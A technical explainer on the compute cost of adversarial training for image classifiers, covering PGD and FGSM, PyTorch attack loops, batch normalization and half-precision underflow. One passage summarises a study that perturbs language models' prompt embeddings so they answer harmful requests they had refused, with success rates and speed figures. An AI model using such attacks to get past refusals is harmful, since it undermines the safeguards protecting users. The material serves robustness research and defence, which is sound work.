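# Systems engineering for adversarial training: mixed precision, large batches and distributed attacks

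## What adversarial training computes and where the time goes

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each possible class. Its behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Each training step takes a batch of labelled images, measures with a loss function how badly the scores match the labels, computes the gradient of that loss (how strongly, and in which direction, each weight affects it) and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A pass is one forward and one backward computation through the network for one batch. Ordinary training uses one pass for each weight update, and an epoch is one trip through the whole training set.

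Classifiers trained this way make mistakes on images with slight, deliberate changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced this weakness to an effect already present in linear models. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, shifting every input by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by ε × m × n. Tiny shifts can therefore add up to a large change when there are many inputs, and even a thumbnail photograph has thousands. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered by a method based on this idea.

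Adversarial training, the main defence, alters each training image to raise the loss, then updates the weights on the altered image. It reduced the error on altered digits to 17.9% in the same study. Each update takes extra computation because finding a harmful alteration also requires gradients.

### The objective

Most later work uses the formulation that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out:

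$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In the formula, x is an image, y is its correct label, and δ is a perturbation with one number for each pixel value. L(θ, x+δ, y) is the loss of a network with weights θ on the altered image. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any δ in S can cause, where S is the set of alterations the attacker may make. 𝔼 is the average over images and labels from the data distribution 𝒟, in practice the training set. The outer minimum is taken over θ, so training aims for the weights that make this average worst-case loss as small as possible.

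In the most common setting, S contains every δ that changes no pixel value by more than ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds the condition that x+δ must remain a valid image, with all its values between 0 and 1. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets an attack change a value by at most eight levels. Some papers, including the one by Mądry and colleagues, write this limit as ε = 8. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, counts 98 models on the field's public leaderboard at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 30 at 4/255 for ImageNet, a far larger collection with a thousand classes.

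Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so every implementation searches for a perturbation δ that raises the loss, holds it fixed, and computes an ordinary weight gradient at x+δ. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the search finds a true maximum of a smooth function. Neither condition holds for real networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. Holding δ fixed also saves computation, because the weight update needs only one pass of its own and doesn't differentiate back through the search.

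### Two ways to search for δ

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, not the weights. If the loss were linear near x, the allowed change that raises it most would shift every pixel value by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. FGSM computes this change in one pass.

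The loss is nonlinear, though, and networks can learn to resist only the one-step attack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier on a one-step attack closely related to FGSM. At ε = 8, it classified 74.5% of images correctly under that attack but 3.0% under a version that took many small steps.

Projected gradient descent with K steps, PGD-K, takes those small steps:

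$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

(The attack climbs the loss; "descent" refers to its negative.) For one batch it runs as follows.

1. Start from x⁰, the clean image plus random noise between −ε and ε on every pixel value.
2. Run one pass at the current image xᵗ to get the gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel value by the step size α, in the direction of the gradient's sign.
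4. Project the result back into the allowed set. This is the operation Π, and under the ‖δ‖∞ limit it means clipping: any value above x+ε becomes x+ε, any value below x−ε becomes x−ε, and anything outside the valid pixel range returns to its edge.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K steps are complete.

Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2. It may range from 92 to 108. If the attack has pushed it to 107 and the gradient is positive, the step raises it to 109 and the projection lowers it to 108.

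Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model with these settings and K = 7. A few steps were enough because the attack's loss levelled off quickly. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were all close together. They took this as evidence that gradient-based attacks would rarely find a much higher loss.

### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack at a given ε, and both must be reported with the figure. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images and, at a single ε, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Each robust accuracy figure is an upper bound, since a stronger attack can only lower it.

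Weak or badly tuned attacks make a defence look stronger than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove the need for tuning. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses; FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class; and Square Attack, which uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. In all but one case they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and in 13 cases the difference was more than ten percentage points. The robust accuracy of the model from Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

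AutoAttack is still the usual evaluation, but it can also overestimate robustness. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the public leaderboard, describes a model whose robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% under Square Attack with 30 random restarts.

### Counting passes

Each PGD step computes the gradient at a new image, which takes a full forward and backward pass. After K steps, one more pass computes the gradient for the weight update. A PGD-K update therefore takes K+1 passes, compared with one for ordinary training. PGD-7 takes eight passes and FGSM takes two.

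*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the same count, "roughly K+1 times more computation", but reports 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 for PGD-7, a ratio of 6.9 rather than 8. Its CIFAR-100 timings suggest why. Ordinary training took 811 minutes and PGD-7 took 5,157, so each of the seven attack steps added about 621 minutes. At that rate, PGD-2 should take 811 + 2 × 621 = 2,053 minutes, which matches the reported time. Training time grows linearly with K, but an attack step takes somewhat less time than a complete training step, presumably because it involves no image loading or weight update.

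Some methods reduce the number of gradient computations. In "free" training, Shafahi and colleagues compute the pixel and weight gradients in the same backward pass and replay each batch several times. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, cut the attack to one FGSM step from a random start. *SORA* (2026) still includes "free" training and FGSM training among its baselines.

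Wong and colleagues also give the cleanest timing comparison, since they ran all three methods with the same network on the same GPU. An epoch of "free" training, with one pass per batch, took 13.08 seconds. FGSM took 25.36 seconds (1.9 times as long) and PGD-7 took 104.94 seconds (8.0 times as long). The older PGD-7 code of Mądry and colleagues took 1,456 seconds per epoch on their hardware. It also makes eight passes per update, but it uses a different network and no half precision, so the time per pass can matter more than the number of passes.

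### Why the passes queue up

The K+1 passes have to run one after another. Step t+1 of the attack starts from the image that step t produced, the weight update needs the finished image, and the next batch's attack needs the updated weights. More GPUs can split the images within a pass, but the second pass still can't start until the first has finished. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Concurrent Adversarial Learning for Large-Batch Training* that even with unlimited processors, training with just a one-step attack takes at least twice as long as ordinary training.

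Communication between GPUs need not grow with the number of attack steps. In *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2022), each machine attacks its own images independently, and the machines exchange gradients only once per weight update.

### Estimating the running time

Putting these counts together gives an estimate:

$$T \approx \text{epochs}\times\text{batches per epoch}\times\big((K+1)\times t_{\text{pass}} + t_{\text{comm}}\big)$$

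Here t_pass is the time for one pass, and t_comm is the time the GPUs spend exchanging gradients for one update, which is zero on a single GPU. The number of batches per epoch is the number of training images divided by the global batch size, which is the number of images used for one update across all GPUs. Image loading and accuracy checks add further time.

Engineers can shorten a run by reducing each of these terms. Half-precision arithmetic and an efficient attack loop reduce the time per pass. Cyclic learning-rate schedules reduce the number of epochs, though with one-step attacks a badly chosen schedule can make robustness collapse. Adding GPUs and enlarging the global batch in proportion reduces the number of batches per epoch. Computing the attack on the next batch during the current weight update reduces the number of sequential passes, the term in brackets, but the attack then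 uses slightly outdated weights. This cuts the sequential passes from two to one with a one-step attack, but would cut them only from eight to seven with PGD-7.

The following example uses round numbers that don't come from a real run. It assumes 50,000 training images, PGD-7, and one GPU that handles 500 images per pass in 0.1 seconds. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Change | Epochs | Batches per epoch | Seconds per pass | Communication per update | Total |
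|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 0.10 | none | 8,000 s |
| Pass takes half the time | 100 | 100 | 0.05 | none | 4,000 s |
| Shorter schedule | 20 | 100 | 0.05 | none | 800 s |
| Four GPUs, global batch of 2,000 | 20 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.02 s | 210 s |

Training time drops from over two hours to three and a half minutes. Ordinary training at the starting settings would take 1,000 seconds. In the last row, communication takes 0.02 of the 0.42 seconds per update, about 5%. In ordinary training on the same four GPUs, communication would take 0.02 of 0.07 seconds, or 29%. Splitting the work over several GPUs therefore wastes a smaller share of the time in adversarial training, because the attack passes don't need to exchange weight gradients.

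The four GPUs could also keep the global batch at 500, with 125 images each. If a GPU handled 125 images in a quarter of the time, which small batches do not always allow, the run would take 2,000 × (8 × 0.0125 + 0.02) = 240 seconds. This is slightly longer than with the larger batch because the GPUs communicate four times as often, but the weights would receive 2,000 updates instead of 500, compared with 10,000 in the starting run. The estimate does not include the loss of accuracy from making so few updates, which can be large. When Zhang and colleagues scaled up the batch with the number of machines on ImageNet and otherwise kept the conventional method, both robust and clean accuracy dropped sharply.

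## Writing the attack loop for one GPU

Someone with one GPU and a fixed schedule can only shorten the passes and the work around them. Copied straight from the formulas, a PGD-K training step for a batch of images x with labels y looks like this:

```
1  delta = random noise between -eps and eps
2  repeat K times:
3      loss = L(model(x + delta), y)
4      loss.backward()
5      delta = delta + alpha * sign(delta.grad)
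6      delta = clip(delta, -eps, eps)
7  loss = L(model(x + delta), y)
8  loss.backward()
9  optimizer.step()
```

This code has a bug in PyTorch. Line 4 computes gradients for the weights as well as the perturbation, and PyTorch adds each new gradient to the previous one. By line 9, the weight gradients are sums over K+1 passes, K of them on unfinished attacks. The mistake is easy to miss because the network may still learn something. Line 6 also lets pixel values leave the valid range, and every forward pass inside the loop can change batch normalization's running averages.

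A corrected version in PyTorch:

```python
def train_step(model, opt, x, y, eps, alpha, K):
    model.eval()                    # batch norm uses stored averages
    model.requires_grad_(False)     # no weight gradients in the attack
    delta = torch.empty_like(x).uniform_(-eps, eps)
    delta = (x + delta).clamp(0, 1) - x
    for _ in range(K):
        delta.requires_grad_(True)
        loss = F.cross_entropy(model(x + delta), y)
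        g, = torch.autograd.grad(loss, delta)
        delta = (delta.detach() + alpha * g.sign()).clamp(-eps, eps)
        delta = (x + delta).clamp(0, 1) - x
    model.train()
    model.requires_grad_(True)
    opt.zero_grad()
    loss = F.cross_entropy(model(x + delta), y)
    loss.backward()
    opt.step()
```

The code assumes pixel values between 0 and 1. Most networks also expect normalized inputs, and the normalization belongs inside the model. If the data loader does it instead, `eps` and `alpha` no longer measure pixel changes, and for each colour channel they have to be divided by that channel's standard deviation. The call to `detach` keeps the last backward pass from going back through the attack steps. Because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, the scale of the loss doesn't matter in 32-bit arithmetic, but in half precision small gradients can round to zero and leave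 a pixel unchanged.

### Gradients for the pixels only

The saving comes from the way a backward pass works. Take a layer that computes z = Wx, where x is now the layer's input, and write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The backward pass can compute two things from g:

$$\nabla_x L = W^{\top} g, \qquad \nabla_W L = g\,x^{\top}$$

The layer below needs only ∇ₓL, so an attack pass can skip computing ∇_W L at every layer. The forward multiplication and the two gradient products each take about the same amount of arithmetic, so this saves at most about a third of the arithmetic in a forward and backward pass.

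Measured savings are smaller. *Lowering PyTorch's Memory Consumption for Selective Differentiation* (Bhatia and Dangel, 2024) reports that a forward and backward pass of ResNet-101 on 64 images took 0.45 seconds with all gradients and 0.37 seconds with the input gradient alone, 18% less. On eight other image networks the saving ranged from 8% to 23%. At the ResNet-101 timings, a PGD-7 update would fall from 8 × 0.45 = 3.60 seconds to 7 × 0.37 + 0.45 = 3.04 seconds, a saving of about 16%. The PGD-7 epoch time that Wong and colleagues measured, eight times that of standard training, shows no sign of this saving.

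PyTorch offers two ways to skip the weight gradients. The first is *torch.autograd.grad*, which returns gradients only for the tensors the caller names and leaves the weights' stored gradients unchanged. For convolutions, which do most of the computation in an image network, the underlying routine takes a mask that selects which gradients to compute. A call in Debian's *grad.py*, a copy of PyTorch's source, turns on the input gradient and turns off the weight and bias gradients. The second is to mark the weights as not needing gradients with `requires_grad_(False)`. The code above does both, for a reason related to compilation.

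In JAX, `jax.grad` differentiates with respect to a function's first argument by default. If the loss takes the arguments `(delta, params, x, y)`, the attack computes the gradient with respect to `delta` without computing weight gradients, and the weight update computes the gradient with respect to `params` separately.

### Memory

An attack with more steps need not use more memory. The framework stores each layer's intermediate results during the forward pass, uses them in the backward pass and then frees them, so each attack step can reuse the previous step's memory.

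Computing only input gradients should also reduce what the framework has to store, because a convolution needs its input only to compute the gradient of its weights. Bhatia and Dangel found that PyTorch 2.2.1 stored the input anyway, and ResNet-101 used 7.83 GiB with or without weight gradients. Replacing only the convolution layers changed almost nothing, because the activation layers before them stored the same data. Replacing both kinds of layer reduced memory use for an input-only pass to 5.24 GiB. Putting batch normalization in evaluation mode saved additional memory. EfficientNetv2-L, a large network, went from 26.81 GiB to 18.64 GiB with the new layers, and to 10.45 GiB with evaluation mode as well.

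These savings rarely make room for a larger batch in adversarial training, because the final pass still needs every weight gradient and sets the peak memory use. Training less of the network in the update lowers that peak, which may explain the large reductions reported in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026). The paper compares ways of training language models against eight-step attacks. On a model with 1.4 billion weights, its low-rank method needed 11.0 GB, compared with 25.4 GB for the method it builds on. On a larger model, it needed 14.8 GB instead of 56.4 GB.

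### Batch normalization while the attack runs

Batch normalization subtracts a mean from the values inside a network and divides the result by a standard deviation. In training mode, the layer computes both from the current batch and blends them into running averages. In evaluation mode, it uses the stored averages and leaves them unchanged. The weight update runs in training mode, but the attack can use either mode.

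In training mode, the attack's forward passes also update the batch norm averages that the network uses at test time. PyTorch gives each new batch a weight of 10% by default. With PGD-7, each weight update takes eight forward passes, and only the last one uses finished adversarial images. Those images end up with about 18% of the weight in the stored averages, and the rest goes to images with only the starting noise or a partly built attack.

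Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) noted in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that Mądry and colleagues ran the attack in training mode, while TRADES, a variant that also penalizes differences between predictions on clean and altered images, used evaluation mode. Pang's group trained six networks on CIFAR-10 both ways, with PGD-10 at ε = 8/255 and everything else equal. The table gives accuracy in percent.

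| Network | Clean, training mode | Clean, evaluation mode | AutoAttack, training mode | AutoAttack, evaluation mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.52 | 83.48 | 48.51 | 48.75 |
| SENet-18 | 82.20 | 84.11 | 48.72 | 48.95 |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.38 | 86.33 | 51.58 | 51.24 |
| GoogleNet | 83.97 | 85.26 | 48.73 | 48.83 |
| DPN26 | 83.67 | 84.56 | 48.50 | 48.30 |
| WRN-34-10 | 86.07 | 87.38 | 52.19 | 51.93 |

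Evaluation mode raised clean accuracy on all six networks, by 0.9 to 1.9 points. Robust accuracy changed by at most 0.34 points, rising on three networks and falling on three. Pang and colleagues recommended evaluation mode because of these results and because intermediate attack steps could "blur the adversarial distribution" in the stored averages.

The gain in clean accuracy from evaluation mode is fairly well supported, though not universal. On a WRN-34-10 trained with label smoothing (slightly softened training labels) and a smoother activation function, evaluation mode left clean accuracy almost unchanged and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.8 points. With FGSM training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

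The robustness differences are probably noise. In the TRADES experiments, evaluation mode gained 1.1 points under AutoAttack at ε = 0.031 and nothing at ε = 8/255 (about 0.0314). A real effect would be unlikely to disappear over so small a change, so the results may well vary by about a point between runs. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at each update, mattered far more. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased WRN-34-10's robust accuracy from 46.43% to 52.19%.

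Another option, not in the table, is to compute statistics from the current batch during the attack without letting the layers record them. In PyTorch, this means setting the layers' momentum to 0 for the attack and restoring it afterwards. This removes the blurring but loses the memory saving of evaluation mode.

### Compiling the loop

By default PyTorch runs a network one operation at a time, and each operation adds a fixed overhead that can offset part of the time saved by doing less arithmetic. In the language-model timings above, the low-rank method cut the time per step by 32% on the smaller model, in line with the estimated reduction in arithmetic, but by only 13% on the larger one, well short of the estimate. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training* attributes the shortfall to overhead such as launching operations on the GPU and synchronizing them.

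`torch.compile` reduces these costs by tracing the network into a graph and optimizing it as a whole. It also prepares the backward pass in advance, and according to PyTorch's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each compiled backward graph runs as if it were a single operation. If the weights required gradients during tracing, the compiled backward graph would therefore probably compute their gradients even when the attack requests only the pixel gradient. Freezing the weights before the attack avoids this, so the code above does it even though `torch.autograd.grad` is enough without compilation. The compiler then has to prepare separate versions for the attack and the update, which makes the start of a run slower.

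The freezing should happen outside the compiled part. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Does torch.compile support gradient operation in the model?* explains that calling `requires_grad_()` inside it splits the graph, which loses some of the benefit of compiling. With half precision, the compiler assumes by default that the backward pass runs under the same automatic 16-bit setting as the forward pass, but the usual advice is to run it outside that setting. PyTorch's *torch.compile has different autograd semantics* (2025) warns that a wrong assumption can silently produce incorrect results, and explains that setting `backward_pass_autocast` to `"off"` changes it.

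Published timings of `torch.compile` on adversarial training of image classifiers are hard to find. The nearest comparison, in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025), is between PyTorch and JAX, which is built around compilation. The paper covers networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations. For its fluid-flow model, a forward and backward pass took 0.167 seconds in PyTorch and 0.142 seconds in JAX, 15% less, but peak training memory was 11.5 GiB in PyTorch and 29.9 GiB in JAX. These figures don't isolate the effect of compilation, and the networks are quite different from image classifiers.

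Memory layout can also affect speed. PyTorch normally stores an image batch one colour channel after another, but many GPU convolution routines run faster when all the channel values of a pixel are stored together (channels-last). Converting the model and each batch takes two short calls. A perturbation created with `empty_like` inherits the layout of x, so each batch needs converting only once for all K+1 passes. The speedup for adversarial training appears to be unmeasured, so the only reliable guide is a short timing run with and without the conversion.

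### Data loading

The loader reads, decodes and augments each batch once, however many passes follow. In the worked example of the previous section, the GPU handles 500 images per pass in 0.1 seconds, so ordinary training uses 5,000 images per second. PGD-7 spends 0.8 seconds on each batch and needs only 625. A loader that delivers 1,000 images per second would make ordinary training five times slower but would not slow PGD-7. If the pass time is halved, PGD-7 needs 1,250 images per second and the same loader becomes the bottleneck. FGSM training, with two passes per batch, needs 2,500 even at the original pass time. Loading is rarely a bottleneck for CIFAR-10, since the whole training set takes about 150 MB and fits in GPU memory.

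Timings in *Ignition Phase* (2025) fit this account. An epoch of ResNet-50 on one consumer GPU took 19.25 seconds with ordinary training and 123.85 seconds with PGD-20, which is 6.4 times as long for 21 times as many passes. If all 21 passes took equal time, each would account for 5.9 seconds, less than a third of the ordinary epoch. Skipping weight gradients in the attack passes can't explain so large a gap. Most of the ordinary epoch probably went on work done once per batch, but the totals don't show whether that was loading or something else.

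Fixed overhead also limits how much time cutting attack steps saves. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports 3.10 hours for standard adversarial training with 10 steps and 2.14 hours for a variant with 3 to 5 steps, both over 100 epochs. The variant used 45% to 64% fewer passes and took 31% less time, though the two methods may also differ in other ways.

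### Predicting the gradient instead of computing it

A more radical saving is to drop the attack's backward pass altogether. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni et al., 2026) replaces it with a linear formula. The method runs the network forward only to a chosen middle layer, uses that layer's vector of internal values h to estimate the input gradient as Ah + b, and takes the usual FGSM step along the estimate's sign. To find A and b, it first records pairs of h and the true gradient from ordinary forward and backward passes on a set of training prompts, then fits a regression to them.

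They tested it on language models, perturbing the numerical representation of a prompt so that the model would answer a harmful request it had refused. On Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, FGSM produced 5.1 perturbations per second with true gradients and 60.5 with predicted ones. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 12.6% to 6.8%, but successful attacks per second rose from 0.65 to 4.11, the 532% increase given in the paper's abstract.

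Predicted gradients weaken the attack much more when it takes several steps. PGD-10 on the same model succeeded on 35.6% of prompts with true gradients and 3.9% with predicted ones. Ciosek and colleagues suggest that the errors compound from step to step. The results also vary between test sets. On a second set of prompts, FGSM's success rate against another model, Qwen2.5-3B, fell from 22.0% to 4.0%.

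These results are not encouraging for adversarial training so far. Successful attacks per second is a sensible measure when searching for weaknesses in a finished model, because failed attacks can be discarded. A training step uses whatever perturbation it gets, and a weak one teaches the network little about the worst case. The formula is also fitted to one fixed model. Fitting took 159 to 260 seconds in one experiment, which saved time overall only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacked prompts, and Ciosek and colleagues warn that changes to the model may require a new fit. Adversarial training changes the weights after every batch. A predictor might stay accurate for several updates, but their experiments attack only fixed models, so they don't show how often it would need refitting or how much robustness would survive.

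## Running attacks and updates in half precision

Networks traditionally train in FP32, a format that uses 32 bits for each number. Mixed precision does most of the arithmetic in 16 bits and keeps a few sensitive quantities in 32. Because GPUs do arithmetic faster with shorter numbers, this can speed up every pass of an adversarial training step. But if a pixel's gradient rounds to zero, it has no sign to show which way the attack should change that pixel.

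### Range and resolution

A floating-point format uses one bit for the sign and splits the rest between an exponent, which sets how large or small a number can be, and a mantissa, which sets how precisely it is stored.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest positive value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.00000012 |
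| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.0078 |

FP16 and BF16 take the same amount of memory but trade range against precision, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes. BF16 covers almost the whole range of FP32, while FP16 covers a much narrower range in steps eight times finer.

The narrow range matters most for small numbers. Between zero and about 0.00006, FP16 values are spaced 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ apart. A result smaller than half that spacing, about 3.0 × 10⁻⁸, underflows, meaning it rounds to zero.

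### The standard recipe

Most frameworks follow *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017). They run the forward and backward passes in FP16 and use a 32-bit master copy of the weights, loss scaling, and 32-bit accumulation as safeguards.

The optimizer updates the FP32 master copy of the weights, and the code rounds that copy to FP16 for the forward and backward passes. Without the master copy, small updates are lost to rounding. For example, FP16 values near 1.5 are 0.00098 apart, so adding 0.0004 to a weight of 1.5 gives 1.5004, which rounds back to 1.5. After a thousand such updates the weight is still 1.5, whereas in FP32 it would be 1.9. When Narang and colleagues trained a Mandarin speech recognizer without the master copy, they measured a relative accuracy loss of 80%. With the copy, the model matched FP32 training. Total memory use still roughly halves despite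 the extra copy, because the intermediate results stored for the backward pass take up most of the memory and shrink by half.

Loss scaling multiplies the loss by a constant before the backward pass. This multiplies every gradient by the same constant, which keeps small ones from underflowing. The code then divides the weight gradients by the constant before the update. The object detector SSD diverged in FP16 without loss scaling. With a factor of 8, it reached an average precision of 77.1%, compared with 76.9% in FP32. Too large a factor pushes gradients past 65,504 and turns them into infinities, so Narang and colleagues suggest skipping any update where this happens. In PyTorch's *CUDA Automatic Mixed Precision examples*, a gradient scaler handles the scaling, unscaling and skipping, and adjusts the factor during the run.

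Mixed-precision training adds up the many products in a convolution in FP32, because rounding each partial sum to FP16 would let errors build up. NVIDIA's Volta GPUs introduced circuits that multiply FP16 numbers and add the products in FP32, so only the final result needs rounding. Batch normalization and the softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities, also do their sums in FP32.

Narang and colleagues trained six ImageNet classifiers this way and matched the accuracy of FP32 training on all of them. ResNet-50 reached 76.04%, compared with 75.92% in FP32. None of the six needed loss scaling, but attacks might, because the gradient of a pixel comes from only one image. In ordinary training runs like these, the gradient of each weight adds up contributions from a whole batch of images, so losing a few small ones changes the total very little.

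### Why pixel gradients underflow

PyTorch's cross-entropy loss averages over the batch by default. If the images don't influence one another, as when batch normalization runs in evaluation mode, the gradient for image i in a batch of N is

$$\nabla_{x_i}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j\Big) = \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_{x_i} L_i$$

where L_j is the loss on image j. Averaging therefore makes every pixel gradient N times smaller. In exact arithmetic this is harmless, because the sign stays the same. The table follows a gradient entry that would be 10⁻⁴ if its image were alone in the batch.

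| Images in the average | Averaged gradient | Value stored in FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 32 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,024 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2,048 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4,096 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

At 1,024 and 2,048 images the stored gradient entry is about 22% too large, which doesn't affect a sign step. At 4,096 images the entry rounds to zero, so the attack leaves that pixel value unchanged. With a one-step attack, the model then trains on the starting noise at that position. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, but the entry may round to zero every time.

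The N in the formula is the number of images on one GPU. Each GPU averages the loss over its own images, so a global batch of 4,096 on 128 GPUs divides pixel gradients by only 32. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) used this layout for its larger ImageNet networks. The risk of underflow is greater on a single GPU with a large batch of small images, and half precision makes such batches easier to fit by halving memory use.

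Underflow can also begin before the gradient reaches the pixels, and the images most at risk are those the network already classifies with high confidence. The backward pass starts from the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. If the network gives the right class a probability of 0.999999, that difference is about 10⁻⁶, and averaging over 128 images reduces it to 8 × 10⁻⁹. FP16 rounds this to zero, so every gradient computed from it is also zero and the image is not attacked.

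Taking the sign can't recover a gradient that has already vanished, as *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) points out. Gradients can vanish even in full precision. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces zero input gradients in its attacks to 32-bit arithmetic and to TF32, a format with the range of FP32 but the 10-bit mantissa of FP16, which recent NVIDIA GPUs use for convolutions. Vanishing gradients are far more common in FP16.

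### Summing or scaling the attack loss

Summing the loss over the batch instead of averaging it removes the factor 1/N, so each image gets the gradient it would have had alone, without extra computation. In the example above, the entry returns to 10⁻⁴, far above the underflow limit. Multiplying the averaged loss by a constant also works. A factor of 1,024 turns 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ into 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the attack does not need to divide the factor out afterwards.

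The change has to come before the backward pass. Multiplying the finished gradient by 1,024 does nothing for entries that have already rounded to zero. In the PyTorch loop from the previous section, the FP16 version looks like this:

```python
# inside each attack step
with torch.autocast("cuda", dtype=torch.float16):
    out = model(x + delta)
loss = attack_scale * F.cross_entropy(out.float(), y, reduction="sum")
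g, = torch.autograd.grad(loss, delta)

# weight update
with torch.autocast("cuda", dtype=torch.float16):
    out = model(x + delta)
loss = F.cross_entropy(out.float(), y)
opt.zero_grad()
scaler.scale(loss).backward()
scaler.step(opt)
scaler.update()
```

The images and the perturbation stay in FP32, and `autocast` converts them where the network needs 16 bits. Summing the loss avoids dividing the gradients by the batch size, even with an `attack_scale` of 1, and a larger value also keeps the small gradients of confidently classified images from underflowing. The gradient scaler checks only the gradients of the weights assigned to the optimizer, so it doesn't detect overflow in the attack's gradients. Checking `g` for infinities during the first few hundred steps is enough to tell whether `attack_scale` is too high.

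Summing the loss over images is safer in the attack than in the weight update. With a summed loss, the weight gradients grow with the number of images, which can cause overflow and would require a new learning rate. The attack avoids both problems because it doesn't compute weight gradients. "Free" training computes the input and weight gradients in a single backward pass, so it can't use a different loss for each. There the ordinary loss scale protects both gradients against underflow. The optimizer divides the scale out of the weight gradients, and the attack step uses only the signs of the input gradients, which the scale doesn't change.

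Attacks that limit the Euclidean (L2) length of the perturbation need another precaution because they divide each image's gradient by its length, and computing that length requires squaring every entry. In FP16, the square of any entry below about 0.00017 underflows to zero. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so a gradient of length 0.01 has typical entries of about 0.00003, and its computed length could be zero. Converting the gradient to FP32 before computing its length avoids this.

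### How much time it saves

Narang and colleagues reported that FP16 arithmetic was two to eight times as fast as FP32 on the GPUs of the time. Whole training runs speed up much less. Wong and colleagues timed ImageNet training in both precisions on a machine with four consumer GPUs. The FGSM run has three phases with different image sizes, and the table gives minutes per epoch for each.

| Run | Single precision | Mixed precision | Time saved |
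|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, phase 1 | 22.65 min | 20.07 min | 11% |
| FGSM, phase 2 | 65.97 min | 53.39 min | 19% |
| FGSM, phase 3 | 114.45 min | 95.93 min | 16% |
| FGSM, whole run | 14.59 h | 12.14 h | 17% |
| "Free", whole run | 52.20 h | 38.76 h | 26% |

The saving was smallest in the phase with the smallest images, perhaps because loading and other work outside the GPU took a larger share of the time. "Free" training may have gained more for a similar reason, since it replays each batch four times and so loads fewer images per pass than FGSM.

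The paper's headline comparison, 12 hours for FGSM against about 50 for "free" training, uses mixed precision for FGSM and single precision for "free" training. FGSM is 4.3 times as fast in that comparison, 3.2 times as fast when both methods use mixed precision, and 3.6 times as fast when both use single precision.

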